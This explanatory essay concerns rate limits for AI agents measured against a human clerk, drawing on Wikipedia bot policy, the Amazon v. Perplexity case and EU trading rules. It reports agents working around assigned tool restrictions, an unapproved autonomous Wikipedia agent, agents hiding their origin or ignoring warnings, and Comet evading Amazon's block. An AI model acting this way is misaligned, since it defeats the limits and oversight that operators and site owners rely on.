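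The agent used about 19 actions per task, or roughly 13 per minute. The volunteers in the typing experiment pressed about 250 keys per minute, so a cap at human clicking speed would hardly affect it. The agent spent most of its time waiting for the model to choose the next actions. When Aggarwal and colleagues made the computer respond almost instantly, the average task took longer, because the agent often received a picture before the program had finished updating.

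On OSWorld 2.0, a harder set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's best setting scored 76.9% in an average of 21 minutes, performing about nine actions per minute. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives the median human time on that benchmark as about 1.6 hours. The two times come from different selections of tasks, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that an agent can finish much sooner than a person while performing few actions per minute. This may be partly because typing a whole passage counts as one action.

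Requiring an agent to use the screen may no longer reduce its success much. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) compares screen controls with an API for the same model on four kinds of task, including navigating buildings and marking objects in videos. The two scores were within four points on all four, and the screen version did better on two. The results show that the method can change how many actions an agent takes without much effect on what it achieves, though these were not office tasks.

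### Four caps for 300 records

The manager could try to hold the assistant to the first clerk's pace by capping clicks, calls, decisions or changed records. The first clerk makes four clicks or typed entries per record, or 360 an hour. This clerk makes no API calls, so the table counts saving a record as one call. It also assumes that the second clerk clicks and types at the first clerk's pace while preparing the script. The last three columns show how long the assistant would take under each cap, excluding thinking time.

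| Unit | First clerk, by hand (the cap) | Second clerk, with a script | Assistant clicks | Assistant calls the API | Assistant runs a script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click or typed entry | 360 an hour | 360 an hour | 200 minutes | No wait | No wait |
| Call | 90 an hour | 6 an hour | No wait | 200 minutes | No wait |
| Decision | 90 an hour | 6 an hour | 200 minutes | 200 minutes | No wait |
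| Record changed | 90 an hour | 1,800 an hour | 200 minutes | 200 minutes | 200 minutes |

The second clerk works 20 times as fast, but only a count of records changed shows this. A count of clicks makes the two clerks look equally fast, and a count of calls or decisions makes the second look 15 times slower, because one script or one rule covers the whole file. A cap of 90 calls an hour would let the assistant run 90 scripts an hour, which could change 27,000 records if each script covered 300.

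Clicks and calls are also hard to tell apart. If an agent clicks on a field, types and presses Enter, Aggarwal and colleagues count three actions, but only one *batch* if the agent sends them together. In *HybridCUA* (2026), a single terminal command can contain several mouse clicks. *RecreationWorld* (2026) counts a terminal command as one call even if it performs several operations, but records calls to the screen separately. It warns that its totals do not measure a common unit of action.

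Decisions seem a better unit to count, because a person can make only one at a time, but no log shows how many a model has made. Counting its responses is easy but wouldn't give that number, because one response could contain separate judgements about all 300 records or a single rule for the whole file. A cap on decisions would also favour the script, which applies a rule without considering each record.

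Counting changed records avoids these problems, and Wikipedia uses a similar unit when it counts edits. The count has to be made in the record system, which receives every change, whether it comes from a click, a call or a script. A log of the agent's clicks is not enough, because in the logs that Bechard and colleagues examined, a click that submits a form looks the same as one that opens a menu.

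The manager also cannot count on the assistant to keep to one method. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), 6 of 21 runs had agents using only the tools assigned to them. Instructions did not solve the problem, but removing the alternative did. In the business study, agents restricted to ready-made tools got around the restriction on 12 tasks by using one of the tools to create a script on the server, which gave them access to data that no tool provided.

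A changed record is still an imperfect unit. One change to a tax setting could affect every customer, and one refund could cost more than 300 wrong postcodes would. The manager also has to decide whether failed attempts count, since the business systems rejected 31% of the changes that terminal agents tried to make.

### How a token bucket works

Software often enforces a rate limit with a *token bucket*. The bucket holds tokens up to a fixed capacity and refills at a constant rate. Each action uses a token, and the system refuses actions when the bucket is empty. KrakenD, which makes software for managing API traffic, compares this to a fair, where a visitor with a pocket full of tokens can take several rides in a row before going back to the ticket booth.

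Fairvisor's *Token Bucket*, the documentation for another such product, gives the calculation. When a request arrives, the system first works out

tokens now = the smaller of (tokens before + seconds elapsed × refill rate) and capacity

It allows the request if there are enough tokens to cover the cost, then subtracts that cost. If each change costs one token, the most changes the assistant can make in a period of length t is therefore

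capacity + refill rate × t

To match the first clerk, the bucket should gain one token every 40 seconds. With a capacity of one, the assistant can make only one correction at a time, and the file takes about 199 minutes. With a capacity of 90, an assistant that has been idle for an hour can make 90 corrections at once and then continue at one every 40 seconds, so it can make 180 corrections in its first hour and finish the file in 140 minutes. A manager who sets the capacity to the hourly allowance therefore unintentionally doubles the limit for that hour.

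Some burst capacity is useful because people do not work at a perfectly even pace. A capacity of ten would let the assistant correct a few records promptly when a customer calls and shorten the full job by only six minutes.

A *sliding window* is an alternative. *HiveMind* (2026), a scheduler for agents that share a rate limit, records the time of each request and makes new ones wait if the maximum number has been reached in the last minute. With a one-hour window, the same method would allow at most 90 corrections in any hour, although all 90 could still happen at once.

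Fairvisor also lets a request use more than one token, so the record system could deduct one token for each record in a bulk request. But a single request for 300 changes would never succeed if the bucket held at most 90 tokens. The script would have to send smaller requests and continue where it left off after each refusal. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for giving agents access to software, requires a refused request to have no side effects, which makes it easier to resume. Without that rule, it might be unclear which records the assistant had already changed.

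### Ten copies of the assistant

If every copy of the assistant has its own bucket, ten copies can correct 900 records an hour and finish the 300 records in 20 minutes, although each works no faster than the first clerk.

A limit meant to copy one person therefore has to apply to the user account, with all the agents working on that person's behalf sharing one allowance. Ten copies would then share 90 corrections an hour, and starting an eleventh would not raise that total. A separate cap on each agent can still stop one faulty copy from using the whole allowance, but it cannot replace the shared cap.

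The organisation needs its own limit if the total number of changes matters, for instance because one person has to check them all. Two clerks working unaided would make 180 changes an hour between them. An organisation-wide limit alone is too loose, because one clerk's agents could use all 180. The account and organisation limits can apply together. *Algorithm::TokenBucket*, a software library, can combine several limiters so that a request must satisfy all of them.

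Existing limits often apply at other levels and count other units. *OpenPort Protocol* requires at least a limit for each combination of access key and network address, so ten copies of an agent with ten keys could have ten allowances. It also suggests limits by organisation and tool. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI set limits for each organisation and count both requests and the amount of text their models process. OpenAI blocks a request that exceeds any one of these limits. Such limits restrict use of the models, but a model can write, in one short response, a script that changes 300 records.

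### When the limit only adds delay

Counting changed records slows the assistant down even when speed would harm nobody. Correcting 300 postcodes would take 200 minutes instead of about ten. During that time the file would contain both old and new postcodes, and the company might send letters to the wrong places.

The extra time gives people a chance to notice mistakes. If the assistant is applying a wrong rule and someone stops it after ten minutes, it will have damaged about 15 records instead of 300. This matters a great deal for refunds, because the money may be hard to recover. It matters much less for postcodes if the company has a backup and can restore the whole file quickly. The second clerk might also get tired of waiting and run the script personally, and then the limit would not have prevented any changes.

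The manager can reduce this drawback by requiring different numbers of tokens for different changes. A postcode correction that the system can undo might require none, while a refund requires several. The manager can also limit money directly. *RATION* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, separates the maximum value of one call from the total across calls. For example, the manager could let the assistant issue refunds of up to $50 each and $500 a day, however quickly it works.

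The company could instead use the second clerk as the reference human and allow 1,800 corrections an hour. The assistant would then finish in ten minutes, as that clerk does. But at 30 a minute, the corrections would come too fast for anyone to check each one as it happens, so this limit suits changes that the company can safely review afterwards.

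## Wikipedia's rules for hand editing, assisted editing and bots

For more than twenty years, Wikipedia's volunteers have had to decide what a person may do alone, what the same person may do with tools, and what a program may do without a person. Some volunteers correct articles by hand, some use scripts, and some run fully automatic programs called *bots*. The English edition has allowed bots since 2002, when one named rambot turned census data into thousands of short articles about American towns.

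### Three kinds of editing

The May 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy defines a bot as software that, once its operator has launched it, can run without anyone deciding on individual edits. In *assisted editing*, a tool finds or prepares changes, such as typo corrections, and a person decides whether to make each one. The policy does not formally define hand editing, which here means editing without such tools.

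| | Hand editing | Assisted editing | Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on each edit | The person | The person, with help from a tool | Nobody, after the launch |
| Approval | None | Usually none, though some tools have their own approval process | Required for each task |
| Trial | None | Usually none | Usually a short, supervised one |
| Account | The editor's own | The editor's own, or an optional second one | A separate one, usually with "Bot" in its name |
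| Speed | No fixed number | No fixed number, but fast editing may count as bot editing | At most 20 edits a minute without explicit approval |

To get approval, the operator posts a public request that states precisely what the bot will do and shows that other editors want it done. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a group of experienced volunteers chosen by the community to supervise bots, then typically allows a short trial. The operator checks the trial edits and repairs any mistakes. The policy quotes an editor called Headbomb, who compares approval to a driving licence. Driving without one can get people into trouble even if they drive well, and having one does not entitle them to drive at 200 km/h in a 50 km/h zone.

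A bot's user page must identify its operator by Wikipedia account rather than legal name, since many editors use pseudonyms. The operator remains responsible for any damage the bot does.

Wikipedia normally bars even approved bots from some tasks. An unsupervised bot should not correct spelling, because its author cannot foresee every case in which an odd spelling is right. The second clerk had the same trouble with customer numbers in which the letter O was correct. The community can make exceptions, for instance by accepting a known rate of mistakes from a bot that reverses vandalism. A person with an assisted editing tool may correct spelling freely because, although the tool removes much of the typing and searching, the person still judges each change.

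### Twenty edits a minute

Wikipedia's bot policy gives three reasons for holding bots to a high standard. They can edit far faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and they can cause severe disruption if they malfunction or someone misuses them.

The norm of twenty edits a minute comes to 1,200 an hour, much closer to the 1,800 records the second clerk corrects with a script than to the 90 the first corrects by hand. But the policy does not base this norm on how fast anyone works. Under the policy, operators should run bots at a rate that lets people review the edits "when necessary", except when a task is very urgent.

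If a reviewer needs ten seconds per edit, checking all of a bot's 20 edits each minute would take more than three people working without a break. The norm still leaves time for spot checks and for stopping a faulty bot.

The appropriate speed also depends on the task and who will see the edits. A bot that reverses vandalism may reasonably work faster than one that renames categories. An approved bot usually receives a *bot flag*, which hides its edits by default from the list of recent changes. Bots without the flag should edit more slowly, because their edits appear in the watchlists volunteers use to follow changes to particular pages. Operators can also make a bot slow down automatically when Wikipedia's database servers fall behind.

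The flag keeps those lists readable, but *The Lives of Bots* (2018) describes flagged edits as disappearing from recent changes so that editors do not review them. Much of the checking therefore has to happen during the trial, before the bot gets its flag. *The Lives of Bots* also reports that operators get frustrated when people mistake a bot's work for a feature of Wikipedia's software.

The bot policy of Wikispecies, a species directory run by the same foundation, treats two programs, AutoWikiBrowser and its web version, as assisted editing because a person has to approve each edit. Only bot accounts may use the programs' automatic saving mode. The policy strongly advises anyone who regularly makes more than 20 edits a minute with these programs to open a bot account. English Wikipedia uses the same rate as the normal ceiling for bots. At that rate, a person has three seconds for each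 edit and is probably no longer deciding much.

Wikidata, a database that supplies facts to Wikipedia, relies more on trials. *Wikidata* (2018) describes test runs in which a bot makes 50 to 250 edits, after which other users vote on whether to activate it. Bots without authorisation faced a cap on their edits.

### Bot-like editing

A person can also do the kind of damage that people fear from bots. English Wikipedia's policy covers this under "Bot-like editing", which editors call MEATBOT after its shortcut. The rule applies to high-speed or large-scale edits that are "contrary to consensus" or that "cause errors an attentive human would not make". In a dispute over such edits, it does not matter whether they were made by a bot, by a person with a script or "even by a human without any programmatic assistance". An editor who keeps making them risks a block in all three cases.

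The rule compares an editor's mistakes with those of "an attentive human", whatever that person's speed or equipment. The policy adds that "merely editing quickly, particularly for a short time, is not by itself disruptive." Under a similar rule in the office, the second clerk could change 300 postcodes in ten minutes if the changes were correct, and the first clerk could get into trouble for carelessly retyping 50.

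Wikipedia judges disruption by its effects but uses the editing method to decide who needs permission first. This is sensible because nobody can observe the effects of a program that has not yet run. An administrator may block an unapproved bot, and the comparison with a driving licence suggests that this applies even if all its edits are good. Assisted editing is more likely to count as bot editing when it is faster, larger in volume or involves less human attention. Anyone in doubt should request approval, and the Bot Approvals Group then decides.

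The rule also covers some edits that contain no errors. A person may count as disruptive for making bulk changes to page code that don't affect what readers see, because these changes fill watchlists and page histories with edits that aren't worth reviewing. People who create articles or other reader-facing pages on a large scale need approval even if they only use semi-automated tools. Editors never agreed on what "large-scale" means, though nobody opposed a suggestion of "anything more than 25 or 50".

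A rule like this is harder to apply than a numerical limit because editors have to agree on what an attentive person would have noticed, and often they can agree only after the mistakes have appeared. But a rate limit alone would allow careless editing at a moderate speed.

### How much editing people do with tools

Bots make about 15% of all contributions to Wikipedia, according to *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026). No comparable figure seems to exist for assisted editing. *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (2022) attributes a very high rate of small edits on English Wikipedia to tools such as AutoWikiBrowser and Twinkle, but gives no percentage.

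In *Exploring the Spectrum between Human Editing and Bot Editing with Wikipedia Metadata*, Wang, Ahamed and Matthews (2026) studied the tags that record which tool or interface was used for a Wikipedia edit. A large portion of the common tags fell between fully manual and fully automatic editing. Some tags that seemed to be only for bots had first appeared on edits by people. Wang and colleagues caution that editors and tools apply tags inconsistently, and that the tags largely miss the use of generative AI.

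This makes Wikipedia's records a poor source for a limit based on unaided people. Researchers can remove known bots by checking lists of accounts, as *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* did, but people usually make assisted edits from their ordinary accounts. On Wikidata in 2018, a very small core of people made most of the human edits, using semi-automated tools. An average across those "human" accounts would mostly reflect people with tools, much as the manager's activity logs could include the second clerk's script.

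### AI text and AI agents

Language models brought a different kind of assistance because they can supply the content of an edit. *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) contrasts traditional tools, which conform to Wikipedia's norms, with language models, which bypass its policies and leave editors to make the normative decisions themselves. This is especially hard for newcomers.

In August 2025, English Wikipedia began allowing editors to nominate suspected AI-written articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion. An earlier guideline told people not to use language models to create articles from scratch. In March 2026, the community extended this restriction to existing articles, by a vote of 40 to 2 according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). Editors may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing if they review the suggestions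 and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from other Wikipedias, under further guidelines.

These rules don't set a speed limit. A person can quickly correct a hundred typing errors with AutoWikiBrowser without breaking them, but would break them with one AI-written article, even after spending a week on it. The ban on engines in over-the-board chess is similar.

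The guideline covers text, whoever submits it, and does not settle how to treat an agent that edits by itself. Such a case arose the same month, in the first week of March 2026, when an account named TomWikiAssist began writing articles on subjects including AI safety. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts that after editors flagged one article as AI-generated, the account disclosed that it was an agent built with Anthropic's model Claude. An administrator blocked it for editing autonomously at scale without prior approval. IBTimes UK reports that the agent had chosen its own topics and that no person had reviewed its individual edits.

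Editors were already debating what to do about agents. Some argued that the rule on bot-like editing covered them. Others replied that an agent could cause concern without editing quickly or in bulk. The Wikipedian notes that TomWikiAssist kept to a human pace and volume, so a cap at human speed would not have stopped it.

The objection is right about bot-like editing, but the policy's ordinary definition of a bot does not include speed. A program that edits without human decisions needs approval even if it makes one edit a day. It is less clear how such an agent could get approval. Its operator would have to state precisely what it will do, which is difficult if it picks its own topics. Wikipedia also does not normally let unsupervised bots correct spelling, and writing an article takes far more judgement.

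Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the March guideline, also sees a difference of scale. Lebleu told Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, that "an AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day" and can cause more disruption than even a person using a language model. An agent that makes one edit every ten minutes, a slow pace for a person, makes 144 edits a day, while a volunteer who edits at that pace for two hours makes 12. A per-minute limit copies a person's pace but not their need to sleep, so a limit meant to copy a volunteer would also need a daily total.

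Enforcement depended on the community's control over accounts. One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features, and the agent stopped. A second attempt days later failed, and an editor found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code since the first. Blocking the account, and later its access to its own discussion page, worked regardless of the code. The policy requires a separate, labelled account, but this does little to stop an operator who doesn't label it. On 19 March, editors reported another suspected agent, which had ignored warnings and hidden its origin behind home internet connections.

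TomWikiAssist's operator, Bryan Jacobs, called the ban an "overreaction", according to Gizmodo. ForkLog reports that he expects such agents to be normal soon and thinks moderators need more constructive ways to work with them. It also cites an editor, Benedikt Kristinson, who said the community had rejected or greatly weakened earlier proposals for rules on agents and language models. In June 2026 Wikipedia's cofounder Jimmy Wales suggested that agents could alert human editors to news they might miss, but he would not let AI edit directly, according to AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*.

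### Edits that anyone can undo

Wikipedia can tolerate 1,200 bot edits an hour partly because every edit is public, the page history records who made it, and another editor can restore the earlier version. The manager could copy this for postcodes by keeping each old value and showing the clerks every change. But the company may not recover the money from a mistaken refund, and it cannot unsend a letter. Most offices also lack thousands of volunteers who might notice a mistake. Approving the assistant once and then spot-checking its work would therefore be much riskier for refunds and letters than the same approach is on Wikipedia.

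Even on Wikipedia, reverting can undo only an agent's edits, not its other effects. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) described unapproved activity by software agents. The foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, believes OpenAI operated them. Almost all of their edits were tests in sandboxes, pages set aside for practice, where English Wikipedia allows unapproved bots to make a few test edits. A few other edits changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently to make it fetch data from other services.

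The agents also made millions of automated requests for data and crawled millions of pages, mainly on Wikidata and the media library Wikimedia Commons. The foundation thinks this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of Wikidata's query service in May. OpenAI said it was reviewing the activity with the foundation and had not independently verified the link to the outage, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*. A cap of 20 edits a minute does not limit how many pages a bot reads, so English Wikipedia's policy separately forbids bots from downloading large parts of the encyclopedia page by page.

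## Whether an agent acts as its user or as a separate visitor

Wikipedia can set special rules for bots because it requires them to use separate, labelled accounts. Most websites don't require this. An agent that shops or books travel usually logs in to its user's account, so it looks like an ordinary customer to the site.

If the agent is its user's tool, like a keyboard, then the user's permissions and limits seem to apply to it. If it is a separate visitor, the site may set limits for it alone or block it. Suppose the office's record system belongs to an outside supplier, and the second clerk logs the assistant in with the clerk's own password. The assistant may open any record the clerk may open if it is the clerk's tool, but if it is a separate visitor, it also needs the supplier's permission.

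American courts have been considering this question since November 2025, when Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shops in Amazon's online store.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet is a web browser made by Perplexity. It runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, describes how it works:

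1. The user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, such as a kettle.
2. The browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
5. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

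Amazon's servers communicate with the user's computer, never directly with Perplexity's. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that an agent like this uses the same links, buttons and forms as a person, so it can work on a site that has done nothing to support agents.

Amazon's main demand was that the Assistant identify itself. Every browser sends websites a *user agent string*, a label that identifies the software, and Amazon says Comet's label identified it as Google Chrome. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written for Amazon, gives the company's account. In November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts it managed, and it agreed to stop. Amazon noticed the Assistant in August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the Assistant, and within 24 hours a new version of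 Comet got around the block. The letter, dated 31 October, gave Perplexity three days to comply. Amazon sued on 4 November.

### The March injunction

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 anti-hacking law that forbids accessing a computer without authorisation, and on a similar California law. Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

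Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's contacts from several social networks. Users gave it access to their Facebook accounts, and it kept using them after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that a platform may withdraw an outside company's access even if users have voluntarily shared their passwords, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. The judges compared Power Ventures to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and goes to the bank carrying a shotgun, and who needs permission from both the friend and the bank.

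On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney applied this reasoning to Perplexity. She called the question close but thought Amazon would probably win because the Assistant had shoppers' permission but not Amazon's. She issued a preliminary injunction barring the Assistant from customers' password-protected accounts while the case continued. Perplexity objected that any platform could now block outside agents regardless of what its users wanted, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the appeals court paused the order before it took effect.

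### The appeal

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August 2026. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "access" as entering the computer system and "whoever" as a person. They wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity is a legal person, but its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges therefore treated the user as the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. The court took part of its technical description from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity.

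According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because that company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, notes that the judges who decided *Power Ventures* in 2016 focused on authorisation and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's servers.

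The court also worried that if Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, customers who used the Assistant might have been guilty of helping. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a civil one, and courts resolve doubts about criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the judges either. They found its argument that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product weak and abstract. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon asked a larger group of judges to rehear the case. The court refused on 10 September, and no judge had asked for a vote, as Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* reports.

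This is a sensible reading of a law about entering computers, but it makes an agent's legal status depend on which machines exchange data. An agent on the user's laptop and one in a data centre could click the same buttons at the same speed and still differ in legal status. Someone setting a limit on how fast agents may act would have no reason to treat them differently.

### What remains undecided

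The case is still open. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies more on contract law. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the judge indicated at a November hearing that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's employees might be viable. The judge has since dismissed part of the complaint but allowed claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). If the Assistant connects to Amazon differently on those devices, the August reasoning may not protect it there.

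In the August decision, the judges only predicted who would probably win. Because they thought Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, they did not have to decide whether Amazon could withdraw authorisation its customers had given. They also left open whether Perplexity might, on different facts, control the Assistant so closely that the company itself would be accessing Amazon's servers.

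That could matter for Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. Muse runs on a cloud computer that it shares with the user, so its requests do not come from the user's own machine. Meta tells users that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity". A court would have to decide whether that is enough to count Muse's access as the user's.

The judges did not rule on contracts or torts (other civil wrongs), and they noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. A company that wins under the CFAA can still be liable for breach of contract. Ropes & Gray give the example of hiQ, which collected public profiles from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit held that collecting public data was not unauthorised access, but a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a permanent injunction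 and $500,000 in damages against hiQ.

If the agent is the user's tool, the user is most exposed to a claim for breaking the site's terms. The law professor Eric Goldman raises this problem in comments on a post by McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. He also recalls Ticketmaster's 2007 win against RMG, a company that, as he understands it, supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets and helped relay their requests. Under the August reasoning, perhaps only the brokers were responsible. Goldman suggests that a software maker may become the legally relevant actor if it helps its users enough, but nobody yet knows how much help that takes.

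The court did not consider how fast an agent may act. Amazon had complained that Comet was disguised and unauthorised, and an agent's speed is irrelevant to who accessed a computer.

### One account at two speeds

The ruling does not settle whether limits should copy a human working alone or a human with tools, because the shopper it identifies as the person using Amazon could be clicking by hand or running a script. A user may be entitled to use a tool even if the site limits every account to the speed of someone browsing by hand. Ropes & Gray list rate limiting among the main defences that sites still have.

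In the office, the supplier could cap corrections at the first clerk's 90 an hour, the second clerk's 1,800 or some other rate. It must also decide whether the assistant shares the clerk's allowance. The table gives the most corrections that one clerk and one assistant could make in an hour.

| Status of the assistant | Cap based on hand use | Cap based on use of a script |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's tool, sharing one allowance | 90 | 1,800 |
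| A separate visitor with an equal allowance | 180 | 3,600 |
| A separate visitor that the supplier shuts out | 90, all by the clerk | 1,800, all by the clerk |

Treating the assistant as a separate visitor can double what the clerk gets done, so it isn't always the stricter choice. The supplier's choice of reference human matters much more, because it multiplies every figure by 20.

A cap on every account is easier to apply because the site doesn't need to know which customers are using agents, but it also slows down the second clerk's own script. In an online shop, a hand-use cap might restrict very little, because someone buying a kettle needs only a few pages and today's agents often click more slowly than people. The cap would matter to a user whose agent compared prices on thousands of products.

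### What each side is defending

According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*, Perplexity says that an AI assistant has "exactly the same permissions you have" and acts only at the user's request. Perplexity accuses Amazon of denying people the right to have an assistant or employee act for them. Users have an interest in this because they may want help with a tedious website or prefer an agent that ignores sponsored products. The site's owner is not a neutral judge of such tools.

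The comparison with an employee supports letting a user have an assistant, but it does not establish how much the assistant may do. A shop can admit a customer's employee and still limit purchases to two per household. A customer also cannot send fifty copies of an employee into a shop at no extra cost.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). In 2024, Perplexity placed orders through its own accounts, and the comparison fits that practice better than it fits Comet. Comet shoppers use their own accounts, much as a diner might ask a friend to phone the restaurant.

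Amazon's other arguments are about harm. Kaba complains in the letter that Comet did not let shoppers add items to an existing delivery, and cites reports by outsiders that attackers could trick Comet into revealing users' data. A site cannot easily protect customers from a hijacked agent that looks like Chrome. That is a good reason to require agents to identify themselves, but a weaker reason to exclude a secure agent that does.

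Amazon also has a financial interest in which agents it allows. It made about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, and agents may bypass ads and sponsored listings. It has its own shopping agents as well. Its security concerns may still be valid, but these interests are a reason to be cautious about letting a site decide alone which agents are acceptable.

Goldman also sees a difficult choice for the law. Site operators need some power to keep out hostile traffic, but they are likely to claim more than they need. If every site's terms could create serious legal liability, people would have to check for permission before doing many ordinary things online.

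### Terms, labels and signatures

Amazon's terms allow an agent only if it puts "Agent/" and its name in the user agent string of every request and stays away if Amazon asks it to, according to ConductAtlas, which records companies' terms. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* reports that Amazon's terms for sellers have similar rules. eBay's user agreement went further in February 2026, barring "buy-for-me agents" and other systems that try to place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission.

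Amazon's terms also forbid agents to conceal themselves by "mimicking the speed or pattern of human keystrokes". Because the rule is about concealment, an agent that gives its name should be able to wait a second between clicks, even though slowing it to human speed could seem to break the rule. Making deliberate typing errors to pass as a person would break it.

Websites often turn away agents that label themselves honestly. Many sites publish a file called robots.txt that lists which automated visitors may read which pages. Search Engine Journal found that on 22 September 2026 Amazon was using its file to ask 99 named agents to stay off the entire site. Muse was not among them, because Meta had published no label for it. Amazon still detected and blocked Muse, but did not explain how. In the notice shown to shoppers, Amazon cited the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed",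 but *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon's reasons were about security, privacy and transparency in Meta's product.

When sites block every agent that identifies itself, developers have a reason to disguise their agents. Site operators who want accurate labels could let labelled agents work at a modest pace, such as that of a customer without tools.

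Amazon itself treats some agents as extensions of their users. Its Amzn-User program fetches live information from websites to answer customers' questions. Amazon says the program may not follow every instruction in a site's robots.txt file because a user can initiate its actions. That reason is close to Perplexity's argument, although Amzn-User does identify itself, as Amazon asks Perplexity's agent to do.

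Labels are also easy to forge, since any program can send any user agent string. *Web Bot Auth*, a method that engineers from Cloudflare and Google proposed to an internet standards body, uses cryptographic signatures instead. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other on its website. The agent signs each request with the secret key and includes the public key's location. The site being visited uses the public key to check the signature, which an impostor cannot produce without the secret key.

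A site can use a valid signature to identify the responsible operator, but not to learn whether a user authorised the purchase or how fast the agent will work. If the site gave each operator one allowance, all of that operator's users would have to share it. Signing is awkward for agents like Comet, because a secret key included in every copy of a browser would not stay secret for long. Sites also can't use signatures to detect agents whose developers choose not to sign.

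Some users have good reasons not to disclose their tools. Screen readers do not normally identify themselves to websites, and a rule requiring every aid to do so would reveal which customers are likely to be blind. Disclosure is easier to defend for software that places orders by itself than for software that reads a page aloud.

### The line in European trading law

Financial law distinguished between people and programs before shopping agents existed. The European Union's 2014 directive on markets in financial instruments, known as MiFID II, defines *algorithmic trading* as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines details of an order "with limited or no human intervention". These details include whether and when to place the order, its price and its quantity. Software that only passes orders to an exchange does not count.

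The investment firm that uses the algorithm remains responsible under this definition, and the algorithm does not become a separate trader. The firm does take on extra duties to notify regulators, test and monitor its systems, and set trading limits. Detailed rules under the directive also require a way to cancel all outstanding orders immediately, and a control that switches a strategy off after a set number of repeated executions until a member of staff turns it back on. Orders from algorithms carry a flag so that exchanges can identify them.

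Speed matters only for a further category, high-frequency trading. One condition is a high message rate, which the EU defines as an average of at least two messages per second in a single financial instrument, or four per second across a trading venue. Most people can't make aimed clicks that fast, let alone all day. But the category also requires fast connections and a system that handles individual trades without human intervention, so a person who traded that quickly by hand would not be in it.

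Amazon and Perplexity disagree about whether an agent is a tool or a visitor. European traders are subject to rules that attach special duties to a tool. A site could treat agents the same way, as tools that are their users' responsibility but need labels, limits and a means of stopping them.

The European test would also count the second clerk's script as automated, like the assistant, because the script decides which records to change according to rules fixed in advance. The clerk who retypes each field would not count as automated. Neither would a clerk who gets advice from an AI model and then enters each change by hand, because under the EU's rules, using an algorithm only to inform a trader of an opportunity is not algorithmic trading if a person carries out the trade.

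## How fairness, oversight and legibility each choose a different human

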